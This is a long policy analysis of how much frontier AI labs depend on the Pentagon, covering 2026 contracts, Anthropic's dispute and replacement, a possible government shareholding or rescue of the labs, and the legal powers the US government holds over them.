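Frontier AI labs depend far less on government sales than Lockheed Martin, which gets 63 percent of its sales from the Pentagon, or American microchip firms in 1962, when the US government bought every chip they sold. Measuring the labs' dependence takes some care, because most federal AI spending goes to other kinds of companies.

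### Counting the contracts

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) searched a large collection of federal contracts for descriptions that included "artificial intelligence" or "AI", and found 1,743 that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026. The government had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts, which had a combined ceiling of $91.8 billion.

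Defense Department contracts made up $90.7 billion, or 98.9 percent, of the potential value. The Commerce Department had $197 million and the Department of Health and Human Services $138 million. But the government has committed only about 8 percent of the total. Most of the potential value is in contracts that price each order separately, and the Pentagon may never place all the orders.

The same three professors have published two different starting points for the growth in spending. In their Brookings count, obligations rose 966 percent, from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) gives the same percentage but starts from $355 million. The $675 million figure must be right, since a rise from $355 million to $7.2 billion would be more than 1,900 percent. *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, a summary for IBM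 by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, also uses $675 million. Someone probably copied the $355 million by mistake from the 2022 count, where it was the potential value of contracts.

Even the correct percentage somewhat overstates the growth, because the latest count covers 30 months of contracts and the previous one covers 20. Over 30 months, $7.2 billion averages $2.9 billion a year, or about 0.3 percent of a Pentagon budget of nearly $1 trillion.

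A keyword search is also a crude way to find AI spending. It counts any consulting contract with "AI" in its description and misses a language model that a contracting officer listed as "software". It cannot separate chatbots from the programs that steer drones. It presumably leaves out classified contracts too, such as whatever the NSA pays for Mythos.

Most of the money goes to companies that don't train frontier models. The IBM summary names Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the vendors that dominate total contract value. These are mostly integrators, which combine their own software with other companies' products to build and run systems for government agencies. A lab can still earn money from these contracts by supplying models to the integrators. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence and targeting, ran on Claude until 2026.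 Public records would count whatever Palantir paid for Claude as money paid to Palantir.

### What the money is worth to a lab

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each contract was capped at $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. The table compares that annual maximum with Anthropic's revenue, using figures from *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan 2026).

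| Anthropic's revenue | Yearly rate | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025, times four | $5.5 billion | 1.8% |
| April to June 2026, times four | $46.2 billion | 0.22% |
| July to September 2026, times four | $67.8 billion | 0.15% |
| Run rate on 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | 0.12% |

The Pentagon canceled Anthropic's contract early in 2026, so the later rows show what it would have been worth. The contract was never large, but within 15 months Anthropic's growth had made it trivial.

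One busy month can inflate the $81 billion run rate, because Anthropic calculates it by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding a month of subscriptions multiplied by 12. But by either of the two latest measures, Anthropic takes in roughly $200 million a day, so the whole two-year ceiling was worth about one day's sales.

What if Anthropic had received every dollar in the Brookings count? The $7.2 billion would equal about 9 percent of its run rate, or 3.6 percent after spreading the money over the 30 months. To see how far this is from a defense contractor's position, let M be a lab's yearly military sales and C all its other sales:

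Military share = M ÷ (M + C)

With C at $81 billion, M would have to reach $138 billion a year to match Lockheed's 63 percent. That is nearly fifty times the $2.9 billion yearly value of all the AI contracts that Denford and colleagues counted. The share could also rise if civilian sales collapsed. If Anthropic received all of that $2.9 billion, its other sales would have to fall to $1.7 billion a year before it depended on the Pentagon as much as Lockheed does.

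The best clue to Anthropic's military sales comes from its lawsuit challenging the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier threatens government systems. Krishna Rao, the company's finance chief, told a federal court that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Defense Department work alone might be at risk, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Even $900 million would be only about 3 percent of the $28.5 billion that Anthropic took in between April and September, and a smaller share of its full-year revenue. Rao's estimate is also well above the $100 million a year that the prototype contract could have paid, so it probably includes Claude sold through contractors such as Palantir. Rao had a reason to estimate high, since the company was asking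 the court to block the designation.

OpenAI's share is harder to estimate because the prospectus it had filed for a stock offering by mid-2026 was confidential, according to PitchBook. Its prototype contract had the same ceiling as Anthropic's. For a company with sales above $10 billion, $100 million a year is less than 1 percent of revenue, and OpenAI almost certainly earns several times that. Google is bigger still. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is the exception because it also launches military satellites, but that business doesn't make its AI models dependent on the Pentagon.

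The Pentagon's money is also small compared with what the labs raise from investors and spend on computing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company had also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power, with $70 billion of that due before September 2027. The $7.2 billion in the Brookings count would pay for about a tenth of the $70 billion.

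Much of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much its customers use Claude, so it could drop as quickly as it rose and leave these commitments hard to meet. But to replace the lost revenue, the Pentagon would have to spend far more on AI models than it ever has.

Military work can even drive away a lab's civilian customers. When OpenAI announced its deal for classified networks in February 2026, ChatGPT uninstalls rose 295 percent in a day. Downloads of Claude rose 51 percent over the same weekend, according to Quartz. One weekend of app data is weak evidence of lasting harm, and most of Anthropic's growth comes from business customers. Still, Lockheed doesn't have to consider this risk, because it sells nothing to the public.

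### What the labs agreed to

The four contracts of July 2025 were other transaction agreements, a type of contract exempt from most procurement rules. They were for prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The public knew little more about the terms until September 2026, when The Intercept published details from more than 400 pages of contract papers it had sued the government to get. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* explains that the companies had promised much more than access to software.

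All four contracts provided for the labs and the Pentagon to exchange information. The labs would give the Pentagon their best language models, brief officials on the models' performance and predict where the technology was heading. They would also comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, they could receive test data drawn from military problems, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for future use. The Pentagon wanted this exchange to help refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

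Google had the extra duties of briefing the Pentagon on how adversaries were using AI, sometimes in classified sessions, and running seminars on responsible use. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies would join officials in tabletop exercises, which are simulated crises that participants talk through.

The labs also agreed to forecast the risks of their upcoming models, so that the military could avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that this lets companies judge the dangers of what they sell. She thinks the labs have given little evidence for their forecasts so far and have favored risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. This is a real conflict of interest, but the labs also know more than anyone else about their unreleased models, so a buyer that didn't ask them would lose its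 best source of information. The remedy is to have the forecasts checked by officials who understand the technology as well as the excise officers understood brewing.

These terms mostly give the Pentagon visibility, the first step in The Cairo Review's sequence. They are much milder than those Lockheed accepts. The published parts of the AI contracts give the Pentagon no say over what a lab sells to the public or when it releases a model.

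The relationship became closer on 27 February 2026, when OpenAI signed an amendment allowing its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Company engineers would work inside the military and help staff install and use the system, and the Pentagon could send them to "combatant commands", the headquarters that run American military operations. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The papers released on Google and xAI contain no such section, but this may mean little, because The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on those companies' classified work.

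Lab engineers in a command headquarters can make the military more dependent on the lab, since they know how to fix the system when it fails. They also give the lab an unusually good view of how the military uses its product. The redacted section presumably covers whether OpenAI's staff could act on what they saw.

OpenAI said that it kept "full discretion" over its safety systems, that the models ran in the cloud and that its own security-cleared staff remained involved (Fortune, 2026). If so, the Pentagon is renting a service and does not have a copy of the model that it can alter as it likes. OpenAI also says its signed agreement forbids using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept argues that the wording still permits anything the government considers legal. Much of the text is secret, so outsiders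 cannot settle the question.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

Commercial chatbots refuse some requests that a military customer may want fulfilled. The public version of ChatGPT, for example, won't help choose which people to hit first in a drone strike. Under one of the contract papers, OpenAI would test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security use with "minimal refusal rates".

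OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that they ever agreed to this wording. The history of the document, as told in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, is confusing:

- The wording appears in an updated contract numbered P00003. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, records OpenAI's agreement to a version with that number.
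- The Intercept had asked the government for final contracts only, and none of the papers it received carried a draft label.
- A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that this was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation.
- OpenAI said that the Pentagon had proposed the wording in a draft, that OpenAI had rejected it and that the department had agreed to take it out.
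- The lawyer later said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, without a date.

A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That would be true even if an earlier contract had contained it, but OpenAI's denial is broader and covers every contract it has signed. The simplest explanation is that an official released the wrong file. The lawyer's first answer and the missing final version are good reasons not to be sure of it. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which it discloses.)

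On either account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse its requests. The February amendment for classified networks has a section under the same heading, on testing and refining mission models, but the government has redacted the text. A model ordered for the Pentagon's own purposes would be closer to McNeill's command technology than anything else in these contracts. The state would decide how the lab built part of its product, even if it had no influence over the version everyone else used.

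Beyond the wording, Khlaaf objects that private companies are making decisions about targeting and safeguards that belong to states. Anthropic's critics in the Pentagon would agree, although she wants more limits on military AI and they want fewer.

### Replacing Claude

Anthropic, which says it has supported the military since June 2024, was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks. By early 2026, Claude was part of systems that other contractors had built for the Pentagon. Anthropic and the Pentagon then fell out over the next stage of the work. Anthropic wanted its bans on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons in the contract, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon had to find a replacement while its forces were still using Claude. In March, the Wall Street Journal reported that US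 Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, even though Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had banned the model.

Rival companies accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI signed in February, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the schedule "definitely rushed". On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that builds open-source models. Only some of these are frontier labs. Nvidia mainly makes chips, and Amazon Web Services rents out computing power.

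The Pentagon also runs a separate portal, GenAI.mil, for everyday work with sensitive but unclassified information. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and is meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. The Pentagon counted more than 1.3 million users within five months, including anyone who tried it once. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon had planned to add Claude too, but the dispute ended that plan.

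The Pentagon's AI portal has over a million users, but the work it does is still fairly ordinary. The portal's version of ChatGPT handles planning documents, logistics and forms. One official who uses the portal said it could not read email or build agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The same official pays for Claude at home and said that 20 minutes with it could match four hours on government systems. This is one anonymous person's estimate, but it suggests that the Pentagon would not lose much if one of the portal's models disappeared.

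The classified systems were harder to change. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. The Palantir systems had switched months before, and Michael expected to finish the rest by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Replacing one supplier had therefore taken more than half a year, even with the government's full backing. That is inconvenient during a war but quick by military standards, since no one could replace the F-35 even in ten years.

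Michael also said some of Maven's users liked the new ChatGPT models much better than Claude, and that Grok was faster than both. He had championed the switch, so he was unlikely to say it had gone badly. His account of the original mistake is more convincing. He said the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", which would have been a problem even without the dispute, because the supplier might have fallen behind its rivals.

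### Who needs whom?

The labs don't need the Pentagon's money. Anthropic lost its military business and still took in 47 percent more from July to September 2026 than in the three months before. The Pentagon also couldn't get a lab to accept its terms by offering more money, unless it spent far more than it does now. It got most of what it wanted because OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted the terms when Anthropic refused them, much as the Royal Navy's Victualling Board could buy from another baker.

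AI labs hardly need the money from military contracts, but they have other reasons to compete for them. The contracts offer benefits such as test data and briefings that no civilian customer can provide. A lab might also want to serve its country, or to keep a rival from becoming the standard in a very large organization. And it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with a government that can hurt the rest of its business.

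Anthropic's experience shows how much larger that second threat can be. Rao put the direct loss of Defense Department work at hundreds of millions of dollars, but thought the government's actions could cost the company "multiple billions" in 2026, mostly by scaring off other customers. Anthropic insisted that the designation applied only to Claude's use as a direct part of military contracts, and that companies with such contracts could still use Claude for other work. Its lawyers may be right, but cautious customers may pull back before the question is settled. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus, made public in October, warned that buyers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

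The prospectus also covered the June export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the government later lifted. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors something similar could happen again. The company's growth since then suggests it avoided the worst losses, though nobody knows how much faster it would have grown without the dispute.

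The Pentagon depends on the labs as a group. It has no frontier model of its own, and neither do the integrators that receive most of its AI money. But because it has several suppliers, it can do without any one of them, as it could with chipmakers once each chip had a second supplier.

The threat to buy elsewhere works only while the models are roughly interchangeable. In May, when the Pentagon was replacing Claude, Michael still called Anthropic a supply-chain risk but described Mythos, with its skill at cyberattack, as "a separate national security moment". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently been to the White House to discuss Mythos. The government was interested in it because it could do things for which there was no ready substitute. If one lab pulled well ahead of the others, having seven suppliers would be of little help, and the government would need another way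 to get that lab's cooperation.

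## Could the state become an owner or rescuer of AI labs?

In 1968 the British engine maker Rolls-Royce agreed to supply a new jet engine, the RB211, for Lockheed's planned TriStar airliner. It accepted a fixed price and badly underestimated the work. The carbon-fibre fan blades shattered when engineers fired a chicken at them to simulate a bird strike, and the estimated development cost rose from £65 million to £170 million. On 4 February 1971 the company went into receivership, a form of bankruptcy.

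Edward Heath's Conservative government had taken office less than eight months earlier, promising not to rescue failing firms. It nationalized Rolls-Royce anyway, because the Royal Air Force and dozens of foreign air forces relied on its engines. It bought the engine business from the receiver and left the car business for private investors. Because it bought factories and designs rather than the old company, it did not inherit the Lockheed contract, and Lockheed had to agree to pay more for each engine.

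Lockheed was close to failing too. It had no other engine for its airliner, and it had just taken a $200 million loss on a military transport plane, the C-5. Its banks would not lend more unless Washington guaranteed the loans, and Britain would not finish the engine without that guarantee. In August 1971 Congress agreed, by margins of three votes in the House and one in the Senate, to guarantee up to $250 million of new loans.

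The two governments faced different problems. Rolls-Royce was already insolvent and no other British company could make its large engines, whereas Lockheed could still borrow if someone guaranteed its loans, and other American firms built military aircraft. The Treasury secretary, John Connally, defended the guarantee mostly as a way to save jobs. American distrust of state ownership presumably also mattered, but Heath's party shared that distrust and nationalized Rolls-Royce anyway.

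The guarantee gave Washington some control over Lockheed's finances and almost none over its planes. Lockheed could pay no dividend on its common stock while it owed the guaranteed loans, and a board headed by the Treasury secretary could demand changes in management. Lockheed still went on bribing foreign officials to buy its aircraft, and the bribes became public only in the mid-1970s. The guarantee ended in 1977, after the government had collected about $30 million in fees and lost nothing.

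Full state ownership did not end disputes over who should supervise Rolls-Royce. Its managers fought with the state holding company that oversaw it, and the holding company's whole board resigned in 1979 when ministers took Rolls-Royce away from it. The government sold Rolls-Royce to private investors in 1987.

### What each kind of support lets a government decide

A government that buys a lab's products pays to use a model, and its influence lasts as long as it keeps buying. If it instead supplies capital, by giving or promising money to the company itself, it gains or loses with the company and can attach conditions unrelated to the products it buys.

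Two recent American deals show how much the conditions vary. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earths, the metals in the strong magnets that missiles and fighter jets need. Moe On Margin (2026), in *The US Government Is Now a Shareholder in 26 Companies*, an investor's blog, puts the stake at 15 percent. The department also promised a price floor of $110 a kilogram for ten years on the company's main product, a mixture of neodymium and praseodymium. Whenever the market price is lower, the government pays the difference:

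Payment = (110 − market price) × kilograms

At a market price of $60, that comes to $50 million for every 1,000 tonnes. The department also guaranteed that the magnets from a planned factory would have buyers for ten years.

The price floor and the purchase guarantee contribute most to securing magnets, because they stop Chinese producers from bankrupting the company by cutting prices. The shares give taxpayers part of any gain in the company's value. Crebo-Rediker (2026) argues in *The Shareholder State* that federal support can greatly raise a company's value, and that private shareholders should not get all of that gain when taxpayers carry the risk. She adds that a loan might overburden a young company and a grant might give too much to its existing owners.

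The Intel deal of August 2025 was much larger. The government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9 percent of the chip maker, using grants it already owed the company. Sebastian Mallaby says in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026) that the deal needed no new appropriation from Congress. Legislators therefore had no chance to set terms. The government became Intel's largest shareholder but took no board seat, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also got the right to buy another 5 percent at $20 a share, but only if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories. That clause is probably worth more to the Pentagon than the votes, since it makes selling the factories expensive for every other shareholder.

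A golden share can give a government more control at no cost. U.S. Steel gave the White House one in 2025 to win approval for its merger with Japan's Nippon Steel. It carries a veto over plant closures and certain other decisions. When U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at an Illinois plant that September, the administration threatened to use the veto and the company backed down. Britain kept a golden share in Rolls-Royce after 1987, which limits foreign ownership and lets ministers block the sale of important parts of the business.

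| Form of support | What the government puts in | What it can usually decide |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | Payment for a product | What it buys and on what terms |
| Loan guarantee | A promise to repay the lenders | Financial matters, such as dividends, while the loan lasts |
| Price floor | Money when the market price is too low | Which product stays in production |
| Minority stake | Cash or converted grants | Very little, unless the deal adds special rights |
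| Golden share | Often only a permission | Whatever the veto covers |
| Full ownership | The purchase price | Who runs the company, and in principle everything else |

For a frontier lab, the golden share is the form of state ownership most worth watching. A veto over releasing a model or selling its weights would give the state much of the control that absorption implies, even if it owned nothing else. The government obtained its golden share in U.S. Steel because the company needed approval for a merger, and a lab might one day need similar approval.

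Between the start of 2025 and 30 July 2026, the government announced 37 deals involving ownership, worth $27.6 billion, according to Hillman's *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (2026). The Defense Department took part in only seven, and the Commerce Department in 24. Crebo-Rediker supports the experiment with government ownership but criticizes Washington for having no settled rules for valuing, managing or selling what it buys. Market strategists expect the holdings to face scrutiny in Congress and the courts, according to Fortune's *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns* (2026).

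### Five percent of OpenAI, or half of everyone

On 5 June 2026 President Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "It would be a beautiful thing," he said. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, connects the remark to growing unease about AI among Trump's voters. Trump made the remark days after Senator Bernie Sanders had called for public ownership.

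OpenAI had raised the idea with the White House more than a year earlier. In early July the Financial Times reported that the company had suggested giving the government a 5 percent stake. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, values that stake at $42.6 billion, based on the price investors paid in March. That is more than the government had announced it would invest in its 37 other deals combined, though its Intel shares have since risen sharply. The talks were at an early stage, other labs might have to do the same, and the plan might need an act of Congress. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a version in which OpenAI would donate the shares to a "Public Wealth Fund".

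Early reports cited by the R Street Institute said officials were talking to both companies. But PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a government stake in the company.

Sanders wants the government to own 50 percent of the large AI companies, but that stake might not give it control of Anthropic. According to The Straits Times, the company's founders hold 50.1 percent of the shareholder vote through a single special share. If the government took half of the ordinary shares, it would get about a quarter of the votes, and the founders could still outvote the government and all other shareholders combined. To gain control, Congress would have to rewrite the company's voting rules as well as take its stock.

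Stan reports that Trump ruled out nationalizing the labs in an interview on 28 September, but answered "I might" when the interviewers asked about taking shares. He said the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion. By early December neither the government nor any frontier lab had announced a stake.

### Why would the state want shares?

Trump and Sam Altman say publicly that their motive is to share the wealth. Altman says he wants Americans to get more of AI's future gains. Trump said of the public, "It would make 'em rich", which Hale (2026) uses as a title.

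Public stakes in the labs would not make Americans very rich. The 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth about $125 per person. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.7 trillion after its first day of trading in November, so 5 percent of that company would add about $250. The half of both companies that Sanders proposes would be worth about $3,750 per person. That is a significant sum, but people could spend it only if the government sold the shares or the companies paid dividends.

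OpenAI may have other reasons for its offer. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, the hosts wonder whether it wants government contracts or a friendlier administration before it goes public. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the labs may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. This seems plausible, because a government that owns part of a company has a reason to keep it in business.

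None of these motives has much to do with defense. A government that wanted military control would ask for a secure supply, as it got from MP Materials, or a veto, as it got from U.S. Steel. It might not need to ask for anything. The government owned no shares in Anthropic when, one week after Trump's remarks about stakes, the export-control directive led the company to withdraw Fable 5 from all its customers.

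A stake could even weaken the state's control over a lab. If Washington held 5 percent of OpenAI and the share price fell by a tenth after it blocked one of the company's models, the Treasury's stake would lose about $4.3 billion in value. Officials would therefore feel some pressure to approve the model. They would also have a reason to favor OpenAI over its competitors in defense contracts, which would weaken the Pentagon's bargaining position somewhat. Sharing the wealth and controlling the technology are separate aims, and a government may do both poorly if it pursues them through one shareholding.

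### If the money ran out

The state would more likely come to own a lab by rescuing it. The East India Company accepted new rules from Parliament when it needed a loan, and a lab that ran out of money would find it just as hard to refuse the state's terms.

Anthropic is not close to needing a rescue. Of its $895 billion in spending commitments, $70 billion is due before September 2027. It had $131 billion before its initial public offering on 19 November, which raised a record $81.3 billion more, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It could pay the $70 billion about three times over. Most of its $23.3 billion loss for July to September came from non-cash accounting charges. Its operating loss was $567 million on revenue of $17 billion.

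The later payments are the problem. If the other $825 billion fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe $82.5 billion a year, slightly more than its annualized revenue at the end of October. Over five years, it would owe $165 billion a year, and it would still have to pay its staff. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September 2026, so the company could well earn that much. But it signed these commitments assuming growth would continue, and growth had already slowed from the previous quarters.

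If investors stopped believing in that growth, a lab would find it hard to sell more shares and would cut its orders for computing power. The damage would then spread to smaller infrastructure firms. Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, explains that these firms have borrowed billions against their chips, data centers and expected rent. Banks, insurers and pension funds hold much of the debt, often through companies set up for the purpose, which makes it hard to tell who would bear the loss. Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, compares this to the mortgage market before 2008. He expects nearly $1 trillion of investment in AI in 2026 alone.

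The first request for help might therefore come from the owners of data centers and their lenders. A loan guarantee would suit both. If it cut the interest rate on $100 billion of debt from 8 to 5 percent, it would save the borrowers $3 billion a year, and the Treasury would pay nothing unless they defaulted. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested something similar in November 2025. The People United's *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a political campaign page, emphasizes her call for a federal "backstop" but omits that she withdrew the remark within a day, and that Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

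Schiff promises that taxpayers will not pay for a rescue. *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that his party could win a lasting majority by refusing one. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* urges policymakers to prepare now for the industry's demands. But such promises are easy to make before a crash. Heath's government made one in 1970 and broke it in February 1971, and American officials insisted for much of 2007 that the trouble in mortgages would not spread.

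The United States also took ownership in a rescue in 2009, when the government pushed out the chief executive of General Motors and took about 61 percent of the company in return for rescue money. This was nationalization by any ordinary definition, but the government did not want to own the company. It mostly left the design of cars to the managers and sold its shares as soon as it reasonably could, finishing in 2013 with a loss of more than $10 billion.

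A single failing lab would probably not need a state rescue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are already large investors in the labs and own the data centers, and any of them might buy a failed lab cheaply. The government would care most about the model weights. An administration would be very unlikely to let a bankruptcy court sell Mythos to the highest bidder. It could block an unacceptable buyer, or approve a sale on the condition that it gets a golden share. If the whole industry collapsed, the obvious buyers would be losing money too, and Washington might have to choose between owning a lab and watching its staff leave.

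So far the market has not collapsed. Anthropic's shares finished their first day 17% above the IPO price, even though American stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). One good day does not prove much, and investors had been selling other technology stocks only weeks before.

### What should become of a failed lab?

Schneier and Sanders have the most developed plan for a crash. They doubt that the labs can ever make steady profits, because a model loses its value within months, the best ones perform much alike, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a little worse. But they think the public would miss the products, so they want the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them. Research would go to something like the national laboratories. Local or regional utilities would run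 the data centers, with strict rules on what they charge. Congress would supervise the work, and the models could be open and free of advertising.

If free models are nearly as good, the public would lose less from a lab's failure than Schneier and Sanders suppose, and the government could fund open models instead. A rescue would also be very expensive. Schneier and Sanders note that Congress manages a research budget of $200 billion, and the $70 billion that Anthropic has to pay by September 2027 would take more than a third of one year's budget. The state could avoid some of these obligations by buying a bankrupt lab's assets without its contracts, as Britain did with Rolls-Royce, but it could not buy the researchers. Schneier and Sanders would put them on civil service pay and let anyone who objects leave, and a great many might.

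The national laboratories are also an odd model for people who want AI to serve civilians. Los Alamos and Livermore, two of the largest, exist mainly to design and maintain nuclear weapons. An AI lab that joined such a system to escape the stock market could end up getting its most reliable funding from the defense committees in Congress.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026), who covers national security, argues that the public should use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies without waiting for a crash, and pay the owners nothing. He thinks a few very rich men control a weapon of mass destruction and are working their way into the security state. When readers took an earlier column as a call for a bailout, he replied that he had not known how much France paid the owners of the firms it nationalized in the 1980s.

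The most obvious obstacle to a government seizure is the Constitution, which requires just compensation for private property. For Anthropic in November 2026, that would have been something like $1.7 trillion. After a crash, the fair price could be close to zero, and the confiscation Ackerman proposes could be legal. But he would use the Defense Production Act, which gives its powers to the president for national defense, so the seizure would put the labs under the control of the security state he distrusts.

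The R Street Institute rejects all of this, including minority stakes. R Street's Adam Thierer argues that once the government co-owns AI companies, officials will have to decide which firms deserve support and which technical approaches they should pursue. He prefers broad taxes and general rules. His case is strong on sharing the wealth, because a tax applies to every profitable company and gives officials no reason to protect any one of them. But the government might wait longer for its share. Anthropic was worth well over a trillion dollars in November while still reporting an operating loss, so a tax on profits would have collected little from it, while a shareholder would already have gained.

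Thierer's position is harder to defend in a crisis. If the government is going to lend to a failing lab anyway, refusing its shares only protects the existing owners. Crebo-Rediker's principle that taxpayers who take an owner's risk should get an owner's return then seems fairer. The Treasury followed that principle with General Motors. Thierer could answer that labs will take bigger risks if they expect a rescue on any terms. That is true, but the prospect of losing most of their shares to the government would discourage such risks more than the prospect of a cheap loan.

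## What can the US government force an AI lab to do?

The US government can make an AI lab fill government orders before those of other customers, bar it from defense work, and limit what it sells to foreigners. It has much less power to make a lab build something new, and a president would probably need a new law to take over a lab. In 2026 the government used or threatened several of these powers against Anthropic, and two courts disagreed about how far those powers go.

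### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, and has to renew most of it every few years. Its best-known power is the priority order. An official puts a rating on a contract, and the supplier must accept the order and fill it before unrated ones. This is routine for military suppliers, who receive about 300,000 rated orders a year from the Pentagon.

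A priority order under the Defense Production Act would be most useful for getting computing power. If a lab sold a model but was short of chips to run it, the order could move the Pentagon to the front of the queue. Using an order to change a lab's terms would be harder. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier doesn't supply the item. A lab could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The Pentagon could reply that the Act would mean little if suppliers could escape it by writing restrictions into their contracts.

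jhallard considers a harder case, in which the model itself refuses military requests because of how the lab trained it. A model without those refusals would be a new product, and it is unclear whether the Act lets the government order new products, even ones as simple as masks and ventilators. The government would also find it much harder to specify a language model's behavior than the thickness of a steel plate, since nobody fully understands how training a model to refuse some requests affects its other abilities. jhallard, an engineer and not a lawyer, still expects the government to get its way in the end.

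The Act also lets the government lend to companies, guarantee their loans and promise to buy what they make. The government used this power in its 2025 deal with MP Materials. Congress has to provide the money, and a company can turn it down, so financing gives the government little power over a lab with plenty of investors.

In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recommend using two less familiar parts of the Act. Section 705 lets the president survey companies about what they can produce. Frazier and Rozenshtein want a quarterly survey of frontier labs that covers even models used only internally. Section 708 lets companies make agreements for the national defense and gives those companies a legal defense against antitrust suits. Labs could use it to agree not to release models with certain dangerous abilities, an agreement that might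 otherwise look like collusion. The attorney general would first have to find that no plan with fewer risks to competition could achieve the same purpose.

The survey power may matter more for state control because companies have to answer, whereas showing models to the government is voluntary under the framework President Trump set up in June 2026. But a survey doesn't let officials block a release, even if the answers alarm them.

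### Shutting out a supplier

A supply-chain risk designation lets the government refuse a company's products and keep them out of its contractors' work. The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

The first dates from 2010 and covers the military's national security systems. Congress defined the danger as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies to information technology across the government. Its broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use.

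Both laws require the agency head to state in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Neither law lets the government demand anything from the supplier.

The 2010 law also does not restrict most of a supplier's other business. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers conceded that defense contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Contractors could also use it under a general license to help write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

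### Export controls

The Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Showing the technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. This gives the government a lot of power over AI labs, because they sell over the internet and employ many foreign researchers.

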